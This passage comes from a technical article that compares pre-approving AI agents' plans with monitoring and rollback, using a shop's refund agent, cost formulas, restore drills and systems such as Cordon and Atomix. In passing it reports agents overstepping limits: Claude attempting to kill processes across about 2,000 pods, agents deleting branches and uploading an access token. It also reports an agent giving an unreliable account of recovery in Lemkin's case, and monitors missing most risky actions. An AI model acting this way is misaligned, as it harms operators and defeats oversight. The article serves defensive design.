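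The main experiment used 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. In each faulty run, the outside service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs (2,406 of 2,880) but recovered in only 46.72% of the matching faulty ones. When the runtime simply repeated the call, it duplicated an effect in 53.33% of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with duplicates in 58.44% of trials. A better model could not have prevented many of these duplicates, because the retry rule repeated the call after any error.

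Idempotency keys helped only with the three of 12 services that recognised them. With keys on the calls, the two newer models recovered in 33.20% of cases. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the rate rose to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses. Before relying on keys, a developer should therefore confirm that the service uses them to remove duplicates.

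The timing of the fault also determines which remedy works. On four tasks with several steps, the newer models recovered at these rates:

| When the fault occurred | Repeat the call | Repeat it with a key | Check first, then repeat if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77.17% | 77.42% | 76.92% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.89% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.13% | 45.98% | 75.00% |

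Repeating a call is safe if the first attempt changed nothing. If the first attempt completed the change, checking before repeating the call prevents many duplicates. A half-finished change is much harder to repair, and checking helped with only one of the four tasks. In another, the fault had left a lock on a Git repository that blocked every later attempt. In a third, the check could not detect a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again. The researchers added the check-first method after their main experiment, and all the services were simulated, so these results are only a rough guide to real services.

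Compensating calls need the same protection. If the confirmation for the new 80-dollar charge doesn't arrive, the shop has to check whether the charge went through before trying again.

### When the restored agent repeats a call

A rollback can cause a duplicate even if every confirmation arrived. A system like DeltaBox restarts the agent just after the checkpoint, with no memory of what came later. That suits an agent trying different fixes for a bug, but the refund agent would see an order and a policy with no record of a refund, and might issue one again. If it also creates a new key for the request, the payment service will treat the refund as new.

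*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a record of irreversible calls that rollback does not erase. After a restore, the system compares each new call with this record. If the agent makes essentially the same call again, the system returns the stored response instead of running the call. If the new call differs in an important way, such as having a different recipient, the system blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a separate branch of the task. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, which also returns stored responses so that a restored agent does not repeat completed actions.

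*ACRFence* uses a language model to compare requests, because a repeated request may have a new time stamp or request number but the same amount and recipient. The model could mistake two legitimate refunds of 80 dollars to one customer for a repeat. A shop could avoid this by using a fixed rule to compare the refunds' order and item numbers.

Stored responses also have to reflect any compensating action. If the shop has reversed a refund by charging the customer again, the old response "paid, refund F77" is no longer true, and an agent that receives it could tell the customer that the money is on its way. The record should include the reversal, and the runtime should return that information when the agent repeats the request.

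### A restore drill

A shop can test its recovery by deliberately causing faults, using test accounts and a copy of its data. The stages in *UndoBench* are a good basis for choosing which faults to cause, because the right response depends on whether the fault comes before, during or after a change. *UndoBench* also defines a fault during compensation but does not test it.

| Fault to inject | What counts as a pass |
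|---|---|
| The agent issues a wrong refund, and the alarm comes after the email | The order, payment and delivery are correct, and the report lists what nobody could undo |
| The connection fails before the refund starts | The customer receives exactly one refund |
| The refund succeeds but its confirmation never arrives | The customer receives exactly one refund |
| A change with several steps stops halfway | The system finishes or reverses it and leaves no locks or partial records |
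| The new charge fails, or its confirmation never arrives | The customer pays at most once, no lamp leaves unpaid, and a person receives the case |
| A colleague edits the order between the mistake and the rollback | The colleague's edit survives |
| The agent restarts from a checkpoint before the refund | No second refund goes out |
| The agent's own credentials delete the main database | Staff restore it from a copy that those credentials could not reach |

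In the second, third and fourth tests, the policy allows the refund, so the agent should finish the task. The shop should also run each task without the fault and leave out cases where the agent fails anyway.

Checking the final balance is not enough. If the agent issued two refunds and the shop charged the customer twice to offset them, the balance would look right, but the customer would have four unexplained entries on their statement. *UndoBench*, by Sah and colleagues, checks both the final state and the history of changes, counting duplicate and missing effects. The shop can do the same with the payment service's list of transactions, which is more reliable than the agent's account of what it did.

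In at least one drill, staff who did not build the system should carry out the recovery using the written procedure, without help from the agent. They should record the time from the alarm until the agent stops, and from then until they have verified the result. In Lemkin's case, a staff member who knew where the checkpoints were could have disregarded the agent's answer.

A few successful drills don't rule out a high failure rate. If 20 restores out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (with 95% confidence, if the trials are independent). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 consecutive successes. Automated tests of missing confirmations and restarts can reach that number, but drills that involve staff probably can't. The shop should repeat the tests whenever an outside service changes its interface, because the compensating call may no longer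 work as it did in the last drill.

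## Working out which approach costs less for a given task

Pre-approval takes time on every task, including the large majority that would have gone well without it. Monitoring with rollback adds little delay to those tasks, but when a task goes wrong, some of the harm may be impossible to undo. An operator can choose between them for a particular task by estimating the delay and expected harm under each approach and expressing both in dollars.

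### Delay

Under pre-approval, the agent has to write a plan, software may check it, and a person may have to find time to read it. All of this happens again each time the agent replans. Since a task of *n* calls needs 1 + *nv* approvals on average, as derived earlier, the added delay is

(1 + *nv*)(*P* + *W* + *R*),

where *P* is the machine time for writing and checking a plan, *W* is how long the request waits before a person opens it, and *R* is how long that person takes to decide.

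Monitoring adds

*n*(*m* + *c*) + *pB*,

where *m* is the time to log and check one call, *c* is the time to save a checkpoint, *p* is the chance that a run triggers a rollback, and *B* is the time to roll back and repair the task.

In this example, which uses assumed figures, a task has 20 calls and *v* = 0.05, which gives two approvals. Each plan needs 4 seconds of machine time, waits 10 minutes and takes a minute to read. Monitoring takes one second per call for logging, a rule check and a checkpoint. Rollbacks occur in 2.9% of runs, as in the earlier false-alarm example, and each takes a person half an hour.

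| Arrangement | Machine time | Human time, including waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves the plan | 8 s | 22 min | 22 min 8 s |
| A program approves the plan | 8 s | None | 8 s |
| Rules monitor the calls | 20 s | 52 s on average | 1 min 12 s |
| A slow model judge is added to the rules | 11 min 20 s | 52 s on average | 12 min 12 s |

Nearly all the delay in the first row comes from waiting for a person, so pre-approval by a program can be faster than monitoring. Approval may take several attempts, though, because only 48.5% of the plans in He and colleagues' test with standard procedures passed the first time.

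Published approval times usually leave out the wait. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median of 33 seconds for the best prompt covers only reading and deciding. In Chen and colleagues' tests, approving every request added just 5.8 seconds to the average task, much less than a busy employee would need to notice a message. A typical wait can also be misleading, because a few long waits can raise the average. If one request in 20 arrives at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning, those requests add 45 minutes to the average wait.

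A task may have to wait for a person more than once even if the plan never changes. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin stops for a person to approve its plan and again for a person to review the finished code.

The last row of the table assumes that the agent waits 33 seconds for a judge before each call. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured this time for a reasoning model on a single graphics processor. The three monitored agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn, so waiting for the judge would at least double the length of a run. Simpler checks are far quicker. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where data came from without calling a model, took a median of 24 milliseconds.

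Monitoring usually costs little money. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a small monitor to predict when an agent will fail. It estimates that each check costs $0.000237 and found that GPT judges cost 9 to 74 times as much. For 20 calls, that is about half a cent for the small monitor and 4 to 35 cents for a judge. Predicting failure is a different task from detecting harm, but running a model should cost about the same for either.

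The cost is much higher if a person has to watch the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studied a web assistant called CowPilot. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and people intervened for 23.9 seconds. Users also had to keep watching while the agent worked, so an employer would pay for nearly two minutes of their time.

### Expected harm

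A run is bad if it would cause harm without oversight. Let *q* be the chance that a run is bad and *H* the average cost of a bad run that nobody stops. Pre-approval stops a share *a* of bad runs before they start. Monitoring detects a share *b* of them, and rollback then leaves a share *u* of the harm, including the cost of repairs.

With no oversight, the expected harm per task is *qH*. Pre-approval reduces it to

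*qH*(1 − *a*).

Under monitoring, the undetected runs cause their full harm and the detected ones cause a share *u* of it, so the expected harm is

*qH*[(1 − *b*) + *bu*] = *qH*[1 − *b*(1 − *u*)].

Subtracting the harm under pre-approval from the harm under monitoring gives what pre-approval saves per task:

*qH*[*a* − *b*(1 − *u*)].

The term *b*(1 − *u*) is the share of harm that monitoring removes. If rollback works perfectly, *u* is 0 and the approach that catches more bad runs prevents more harm. Monitoring removes no harm if rollback can't help at all (*u* = 1), so even a weak approver is then better, however many bad runs the monitor catches.

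An alarm should count towards *b* only if it leads to a useful response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the faulty belief, plan or data. Often the agents planned a new step but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one. The sample leaves out any runs in which a response worked, so it can't provide a value for *b*. Also, a language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its accuracy.

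The same study suggests that a rollback often has to include a change to the task. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The half-hour assumed for each rollback should therefore include time to find and correct the cause.

Pre-approval is worth choosing if its saving is larger than its net extra cost *K*, which could be made up as follows (all figures are assumed and rounded):

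| Item | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Two plan reviews of one minute each, at 60 dollars an hour | 2 dollars |
| 21 minutes of extra delay, at 3 dollars an hour | 1 dollar |
| Refusing 10% of good plans, at 30 dollars each | 3 dollars |
| Avoiding false rollbacks in 2% of good runs, at 50 dollars each | −1 dollar |
| Net extra cost *K* | 5 dollars |

The 10% refusal rate is within the 8% to 14% that Hossain and colleagues measured for legitimate single requests. The hourly cost of delay varies the most between tasks. Three dollars an hour might be reasonable for a report due next week, but it would be too low for a customer waiting in a chat window.

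### Two worked cases

Suppose that *q* = 0.01, *H* = 10,000 dollars, *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.9 and *K* = 5 dollars. Without oversight, the expected harm is 100 dollars per task. In the first case, an agent edits code in a sandbox with no access to outside services, and restoring a checkpoint removes nearly all the harm. In the second, the agent sends a batch of payments, and the company can recover money only from recipients who return it.

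| | Code edits in a sandbox | Payment batch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that rollback leaves, *u* | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Harm that pre-approval removes | 70 dollars | 70 dollars |
| Harm that monitoring removes | 85.50 dollars | 18 dollars |
| Saving from pre-approval | −15.50 dollars | 52 dollars |
| Saving after the extra cost | −20.50 dollars | 47 dollars |
| Cheaper approach | Monitoring | Pre-approval |

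Only *u* differs between the two cases. Setting the saving equal to *K* and solving for *u* gives the break-even point:

*u* = 1 − (*a* − *K*/*qH*)/*b* = 1 − (0.7 − 0.05)/0.9 ≈ 0.28.

Pre-approval is cheaper if rollback would leave more than about 28% of the harm.

For small losses, reversibility hardly matters. If the refund agent wrongly pays out 80 dollars in one run in 100, the expected harm is 80 cents per run. Pre-approval would cost 5 dollars per run and save at most 56 cents, even if the shop never recovered any money.

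Other published cost models weigh human review against harm but don't include rollback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. If a review costs *r*, an unreviewed action causes expected harm *h*, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the cheapest share is

(*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1.5 and *h* at 30% of *r*, it is 78%. The model shows why some review can pay even when a single action is expected to cause less harm than a review costs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) multiplies the extra cost of a human decision by how often a case is likely to need one, then adds a penalty for errors the agent makes alone. Neither formula separates a mistake in a sandbox from an equally expensive payment, unless the operator adjusts the harm figure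 by hand.

### How much depends on *a* and *b*

The break-even point depends heavily on the quality of the two checks. This table keeps *qH* at 100 dollars and *K* at 5 dollars. Pre-approval is cheaper when *u* is above the figure shown.

| Share that pre-approval stops | Monitor detects 50% | Monitor detects 70% | Monitor detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
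| 70% | Always cheaper | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 90% | Always cheaper | Always cheaper | 0.06 |

Published measurements differ enough to reverse the result in both worked cases. With *a* = 0.136 and *b* = 0.89, the rates for people and auto mode in Anthropic's study with planted commands, pre-approval of the payment batch goes from saving 52 dollars to costing 4.20 dollars more than monitoring. But an accountant reading a payment plan might do much better than testers judging single commands. Auto mode also blocks commands before they run, so its 89% rate does not depend on rollback.

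A test on different tasks gave a much lower value for *b*. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old code branches and restarting services, that varied how precisely the user described the task. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and flagged 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). With *b* = 0.19, pre-approval would save 51.95 dollars even in the sandbox. The scenarios tested difficult requests, so the miss rate on everyday work is probably lower. Both results come from the same product, so an operator can't take *b* from a product's published score unless the test resembles their own tasks.

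The value of *a* also has an upper limit, because no approver can catch mistakes the agent makes later or side effects the plan does not mention, such as the notification in Zhang and colleagues' example.

### What the average hides

The value of *u* should be the share of harm that rollback can't repair, not the share of bad runs. For example, 100 bad runs could have an average loss of 10,000 dollars because 99 cost 1,000 dollars each and one costs 901,000 dollars. If rollback completely repairs the 99 smaller losses but none of the large one, it fails in only 1% of the runs but leaves about 90% of the harm unrepaired. Entering *u* = 0.01 in the formula gives −19.10 dollars, which favours monitoring. The correct value, about 0.90, gives a saving of 61 dollars from pre-approval. For the same reason, *a* and *b* should measure the share of harm in the runs that each check catches, not just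 the share of runs.

The operator may not know about the most damaging kind of bad run. If one bad run in 100 is of this kind, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 bad runs will include none. Near misses can help reveal it. In one session at Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, so an operator who counted only actual losses would record none for this session.

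A company that could not survive a $901,000 loss should not rely on the average. It needs a firm limit on how much the agent can move or delete, because an approver who stops 70% of bad runs would still let the other 30% through.

Operators may also leave out harm to other people. Suppose a bad run costs a company 10,000 dollars and rollback would leave 20% of that unrecovered. Pre-approval then costs 2 dollars more per task than monitoring. If the same run also costs suppliers 5,000 dollars, none of which rollback can restore, the total harm is 15,000 dollars, *u* rises to 0.47, and pre-approval saves 33 dollars per task.

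*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file does not withdraw a release people have already downloaded. It also argues that an outsider should be able to challenge an agent's action without access to the company's systems. Otherwise, the company may never learn about the suppliers' losses and keep underestimating *H*.

The formula also can't show whether both checks miss the same runs. In Anthropic's study, people refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Some commands were apparently hard for both people and auto mode to catch. The same could happen if one model reviews the refund plan and a similar model monitors the run, because both might misread the clearance clause.

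Shared errors don't change which approach costs less on its own, but they affect how much harm remains if an operator uses both. If the approver catches 70% of bad runs (*a* = 0.7) and the monitor catches 90% (*b* = 0.9), 3% of bad runs get past both when their errors are independent. If the approver also misses everything that the monitor misses, 10% do.

### Published figures and what to measure locally

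Researchers have measured machine time and monitoring costs well enough for a first estimate. The evidence for the other quantities is weaker:

- **Waiting time.** This depends on the operator's own staff and working hours. The operator should record how long requests wait separately from how long people take to read them.
- ***q*, the chance of a bad run.** Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These were sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the figures are not rates for ordinary work. An operator can review a random sample, but it has to be large. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, the 95% confidence interval for *q* is about 0.5% to 1.8%.
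- ***H*, the cost of a bad run.** Only the operator can estimate this, from past losses, near misses and complaints.
- ***a*, the share that pre-approval stops.** Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe single requests, depending on the prompt. Nobody has published a comparable figure for faulty plans in real use. Besides tests with planted faults, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal.
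- ***b*, the share that monitoring detects.** The 89.2% that Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected came with false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Given the range of results for auto mode, an operator should test the monitor on their own tasks.
- ***u*, the share of harm that rollback leaves.** This has the least evidence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action affected a shared or outside system. Restore drills are the best source.

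A single value of *u* for all coding work would be a poor guide. Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes deleting remote code branches, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting changes to a production database. A deleted branch may be recoverable from a colleague's copy. Cancelling the token stops further use but does not undo what someone has already done with it. The database change could be the most expensive of the three if it succeeded and there was no recent backup.

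### Delay, flexibility and planning compared

The harm formula doesn't show how much freedom the agent keeps or how much someone must work out before it starts.

| | Pre-approval of the plan | Monitoring with rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Comes before the first call and again at each replanning. It is usually seconds with a program and can be hours with a person. | Small for each call if the checks are fast. Most of the delay falls on the few runs that need a rollback, including false alarms. |
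| Flexibility | Low under strict execution, because the agent can respond only to situations that the plan covers. Anything else needs a new plan and another approval. | High, because the agent can choose each call from the latest result. Limits are still necessary for calls that nobody can undo. |
| Planning by the agent | High. It must know which tools it will need, what data they return and where the task could branch. | Low. It needs only the next step, although thinking further ahead may still improve its work. |
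| Preparation by the operator | Someone must write rules or train approvers, and decide what a plan has to contain. | Someone must set up logs, checkpoints and compensations before the first run, and keep staff available for alarms. |

Holding the agent to an approved plan makes it less flexible, and the cost of that belongs in *K*. Suppose it leaves an additional 20% of tasks unfinished, and each takes 20 dollars of staff time to complete (both figures are assumed). The net extra cost then rises from 5 to 9 dollars, which moves the break-even point from 0.28 to 0.32. Pre-approval is still much cheaper for the payment batch. The share of unfinished tasks could be much higher for exploratory work such as debugging, and an operator should measure it by running the same tasks with and without a fixed plan.

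## Combining the two approaches

The sandbox and the payment batch each suited a single approach because nearly all their calls were of one kind. Many tasks mix calls that a checkpoint can undo with irreversible ones. The refund agent, for example, reads two records and then makes three calls that are hard or impossible to reverse. An operator can let such an agent work freely during one part of the task and require approval for the rest.

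There are four main ways to combine the two approaches, and they treat the clearance lamp differently. The examples below therefore return to order 4417, which the agent plans to refund although the policy excludes it.

### Acting freely until a call is hard to undo

The agent makes read-only and exactly reversible calls without asking. Before the first call outside those two classes, it stops and submits a plan for the rest of the task. For order 4417, the request could look like this:

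```
From the log
  Order 4417: clearance lamp, 80 dollars, not yet shipped
  Policy, version 12: "Clearance goods are not refundable"
Agent's conclusion: refund allowed

Calls awaiting approval
  1. cancel shipment S92 (courier collects Tuesday 10:00)
  2. refund 80 dollars to the card used for the order
  3. email a confirmation to the address on the order
```

The approver can now see that the agent's conclusion contradicts the policy. No plan written before the two reads could have shown this. As before, software should fill in the request, in this case by copying the order and the clause from the log.

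It is better for the agent to stop for approval before the first call whose reversal would cost money or depend on another company. Only the email is strictly irreversible, but if the agent were to cancel the shipment and issue the refund before asking, the approver would be judging a message about a refund it had already issued.

This arrangement also makes detection delay less important. If every free call is reversible, *r* = 1 in the earlier formula, so *r*^*k* = 1 however many calls run before the alarm. A monitor that takes five minutes is fast enough if the agent can't go past the approval point until the monitor has finished. After approval, a gate should accept only the approved calls, since in Soteria's tests a verified plan prevented few violations when the agent could ignore it.

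The drawback is that the approver decides in the middle of the task, and the order can change while the agent waits. A simple safeguard is to compare the record's version number before and after the wait and refuse the call if it has changed. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that this also blocks calls after harmless changes. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is ready for release. A routine audit update and a failed validation would both advance the version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. The shop should therefore check the facts that matter, such as whether the order is still pending and still costs 80 dollars, and ignore harmless changes such as a colleague's note about the doorbell.

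### Approving limits in advance

An approver can also set limits once and let the agent choose its own calls within them. A gate enforces the limits, and a monitor looks for mistakes that they allow. For the refund agent, the approval could be:

```
Until Friday 18:00, the agent may
  refund only to the card used for the order
  refund at most 100 dollars per order, and only once
  refund at most 1,000 dollars a day in total
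  email only the address on the order
For anything else, ask
```

The 80-dollar refund for the lamp meets all these limits, so they would not prevent it, but they do cap the total loss from such errors. If a weekly review finds that the agent has been misreading the clause, the agent will have wrongly paid out at most 7,000 dollars. Without the daily total, that maximum would depend on the number of orders, and at an assumed 200 orders a day it could reach 140,000 dollars.

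Limits that sound cautious can still be too broad. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed 236,532 records of machine-translated text for Wikipedia, each reviewed by a person before publication. They tried a rule that skipped the review if the text was short, came from a low-risk subject area and passed checks on terminology and structure. The rule removed another 8.2% of the reviews on top of those saved by reusing earlier decisions, but in about 63% of these extra cases, the outcome without review differed from the human's decision. Some of the human edits may have been matters of taste, so the 63% is not an error rate. But the checks did not cover awkward phrasing or word order, which people often corrected.

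A narrower rule, which skipped review only for documentation changes, worked much better on 33,056 code changes written by agents. Combined with reusing earlier decisions, it removed 8.5% of the reviews, and the outcome differed from the human decision in about 1% of those cases. A shop can test its own limits the same way before adopting them, by counting how often staff refused or changed past refunds that the limits would have allowed.

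An approval can also specify the result and let the agent choose the tool calls. EffectMatch, the system by Zhang and colleagues, compares actual changes with approved ones, and can use business rules to determine the permitted result from the state of an order. If a customer asks to cancel the items that have not shipped, the rules determine which items qualify, how much to refund and how. Nothing else may change. In tests on 12 such tasks, EffectMatch rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault.

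This would catch the clearance mistake if the order record marks clearance items. But it requires a program that can work out the right answer, and a shop with such a program needs the agent mainly to understand the request and talk to the customer.

### Approving a few steps at a time

Staged approval, described earlier, suits tasks in which hard-to-undo calls occur throughout and each response determines what the agent should do next. The refund could have one stage for the cancellation and payment and another for the email, so the approver could check the email against the actual payment.

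Two approvals are excessive for an 80-dollar refund, and longer tasks need more. A task of *n* calls split into stages of *s* calls needs *n*/*s* approvals, rounded up. A 20-call task with five calls per stage needs four approvals, which take 44 minutes at the 11 minutes each assumed in the previous section. Staged approval by a person therefore makes sense only when mistakes are expensive and someone can stay with the task.

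A program can judge many more stages. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles:

1. The agent explores the data with code that only reads.
2. It writes and runs the code for the next step of the analysis.
3. Software checks the step for errors, asks a model to review it, and measures whether the evidence from the exploration makes a small second model more confident in the code. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent may not have based the code on the data.
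4. If the step passes, its results go into the workspace and the agent's memory. Otherwise the system discards the attempt, gives the agent the reason and lets it try again, up to twice.

They compared it with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, using the same underlying model in both.

| Model | Score: Claude Code | Score: short cycles | Cost per task: Claude Code | Cost per task: short cycles |
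|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64.0% | 74.6% | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.12 | $0.61 |

Discarding failed attempts seems to improve performance. On the environmental-science tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and memory. This supports the earlier advice to correct an agent's record as well as its files after a rollback.

The results do not show that short stages prevent harm. Nobody approved the steps, none of the tasks affected an outside service, and the score measures only whether the analysis was right. The agent also took about 23 coding steps per task (compared with 9 for Claude Code), too many for a person to reasonably approve one by one.

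### Working on staged state and approving the result

The agent can also do the whole task on staged state, with an approver judging the result before it takes effect. This keeps the advantage Patil and colleagues saw in judging outcomes, while still letting the approver refuse before any harm occurs.

*Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes a suitable method for the shop's order database, although its purpose is to evaluate agents. The method keeps the real data in one table and the agent's changes in another. The agent reads the two merged, so order 4417 appears as cancelled to the agent and as pending to everyone else. If the approver accepts the result, the shop can copy the changes into the real table. If not, it deletes them.

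The cancellation request to the courier, the refund and the email wait in a queue for approval. The approver can read the email the customer would receive and would notice if it contained another customer's address, which a plan with the step "email a confirmation" cannot show.

#### How Cordon works

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that judges a task as a whole, works this way:

1. It intercepts each tool call once the arguments are known but before the tool runs, and assigns the call to the current task.
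2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent's later reads include these changes, but nobody else sees them.
3. It puts messages, network requests and other outside effects into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has sent it.
4. It gives every tool result an identifier and records which later results, file changes and outside effects used it.
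5. At the end, it checks the whole record against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. It can ask a person to approve a particular action.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits by moving the file changes into the real workspace and sending the approved outbox entries. Otherwise it discards both.

Cordon can catch the leak in the outage example by using the record of which results fed which actions. The record links the log containing the access key to the summary, and the summary to the chat message. One of Cordon's rules forbids any such path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, even if the message no longer quotes the key exactly. The protection depends on the record being complete, which is as hard to ensure here as in the refund agent's log.

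Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the constraints *C*ₜ that apply at the time of the commit, all outside effects *E* are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse the file writes *W* and deletions *D*. A permission withdrawn during the task therefore no longer counts.

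A crash during the commit could leave half the changes in place. Before it starts, Cordon therefore saves a manifest, which is a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a restart, its response depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | Response after the restart |
|---|---|
| Cordon has prepared the task, with no sign that any command ran | Abort |
| Some commands have run | Ask a person, because Cordon can't tell how far the last one got |
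| The final check is under way | Repeat the check |
| The manifest exists, but the commit is incomplete | Finish if the files still match the manifest, otherwise roll back |
| An outside effect has gone out | Do not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

If Cordon crashed just after sending the 80-dollar refund, it would leave the refund for someone to check and would not risk paying twice.

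#### What Cordon's tests found

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. In one, a routine-looking helper command adds a line to the settings for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command stays inside the permitted folder but deletes far more than it should.

| Set-up | Stopped before commit | Caught afterwards | Missed |
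|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Checks modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Each workflow tested one defence against one risk, so the 14 doesn't measure what a company would stop by using several of these defences together. Chen and colleagues also wrote the workflows themselves, and a commercial product might do better than their imitation of it.

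Cordon's 45 means only that it caught every harmful effect while there was still time to refuse it. If a person then approves the effect, it presumably goes ahead, and the tests did not measure how well people make that decision.

The researchers ran the same workflows under three approval policies:

| Policy | Mean task time, including approval waits | Model calls, all tasks | Approval requests |
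|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve every case | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Reject risky cases | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

Approving every case added 5.80 seconds, or 22.7%, to the average task. The paper does not explain how the researchers produced the approval waits, but the reported times allow a rough estimate of their length. Without the waits, tasks under Cordon took about 18.4 to 19.3 seconds, which is 24.6% to 27.9% less than tasks without Cordon. With one approval per task, each wait must have averaged 12 to 13 seconds. Such short waits, under fixed policies, suggest that either a script or a person standing by answered the requests.

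The shorter time, excluding the waits, is also hard to generalise. Chen and colleagues attribute it to Cordon ending unsafe runs early, but ordinary work has few unsafe runs. Ending runs early explains the savings when Cordon rejects a case, but it is less clear why the agent made the fewest model calls when every case was approved.

For rollback, they replayed five scripted failures in 15 trials, without a language model, and compared Cordon with commands in Git:

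| Method | Rollback, median | Full recovery, median | Differences left, median | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Full recovery includes running the failed step, undoing it and checking that the task can continue. Cordon took longer overall because it does more work before anything fails, but an extra 79 milliseconds hardly matters if the result is correct. Git restore left 73 differences because it does not remove new files that Git was not tracking. Adding the clean command removed those files, but recovery still failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

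Cordon covers only the calls that pass through it. It doesn't protect against a plugin that contacts a server by itself, or a tool with side effects that Cordon can't observe. Cordon either blocks such a call or records that the call crossed the boundary. Because every workflow in the main test contains a risk, the test can't measure how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work. On ordinary tasks, the agent completed 90.0% of a sample from τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed all of a sample from Terminal-Bench both with and without Cordon.

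### When a later call needs a real response

Staging causes problems when the agent needs a response from a service that has not yet received the request. Suppose the confirmation email has to include the refund number. While the refund waits in the outbox, the payment service has not issued a number, and nobody knows whether it will accept the refund.

If the email only needs to quote the number, the agent can leave a placeholder for software to fill in after the refund goes through. But if the agent has to read the response before deciding what to do, the shop must split the task at that point. The shop would approve and commit the cancellation and the refund, and the agent would then write the email using the real response. This is staged approval again, and the stage ends where the agent needs the missing response.

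Another solution is to hold back fewer calls. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, also called Atomix, for tasks such as booking a trip. It runs reversible and compensable calls immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations for the flight, hotel and car. Atomix holds only the irreversible email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. The refund agent could get its refund number this way, but if the approver then rejected the task, the shop would have to charge the customer again.

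Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with emails that should not go out, for example because a later step had failed or the information had become outdated. Each method faced 500 such cases:

| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| Send at once, compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as reversible | 300 |

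Two other methods that held the email until commit also sent none. Holding the message is therefore what prevents the leak, and it fails if someone misclassifies the call. In a parallel test with 500 emails that should go out, every method sent them all.

A system that holds several calls still can't guarantee that all of them will succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary outside services offer no way to commit several calls together, so Atomix releases held calls one at a time and records which ones went through. The shop should therefore release the email last, and its plan still needs the undo path in case the refund is refused.

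Waiting for approval can itself cause harm. In the staged version of order 4417, the shipment appears as cancelled, but the courier hasn't been told. If the approver answers on Tuesday at 10:30, the courier will already have collected the lamp. A held call needs an expiry time, after which the agent has to reassess the situation.

### Making approval at commit reliable

Like a checkpoint, a staged copy has to cover data and running programs together. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses Python to analyse a database. If the system stages only Python, the agent's trial changes reach the real database.

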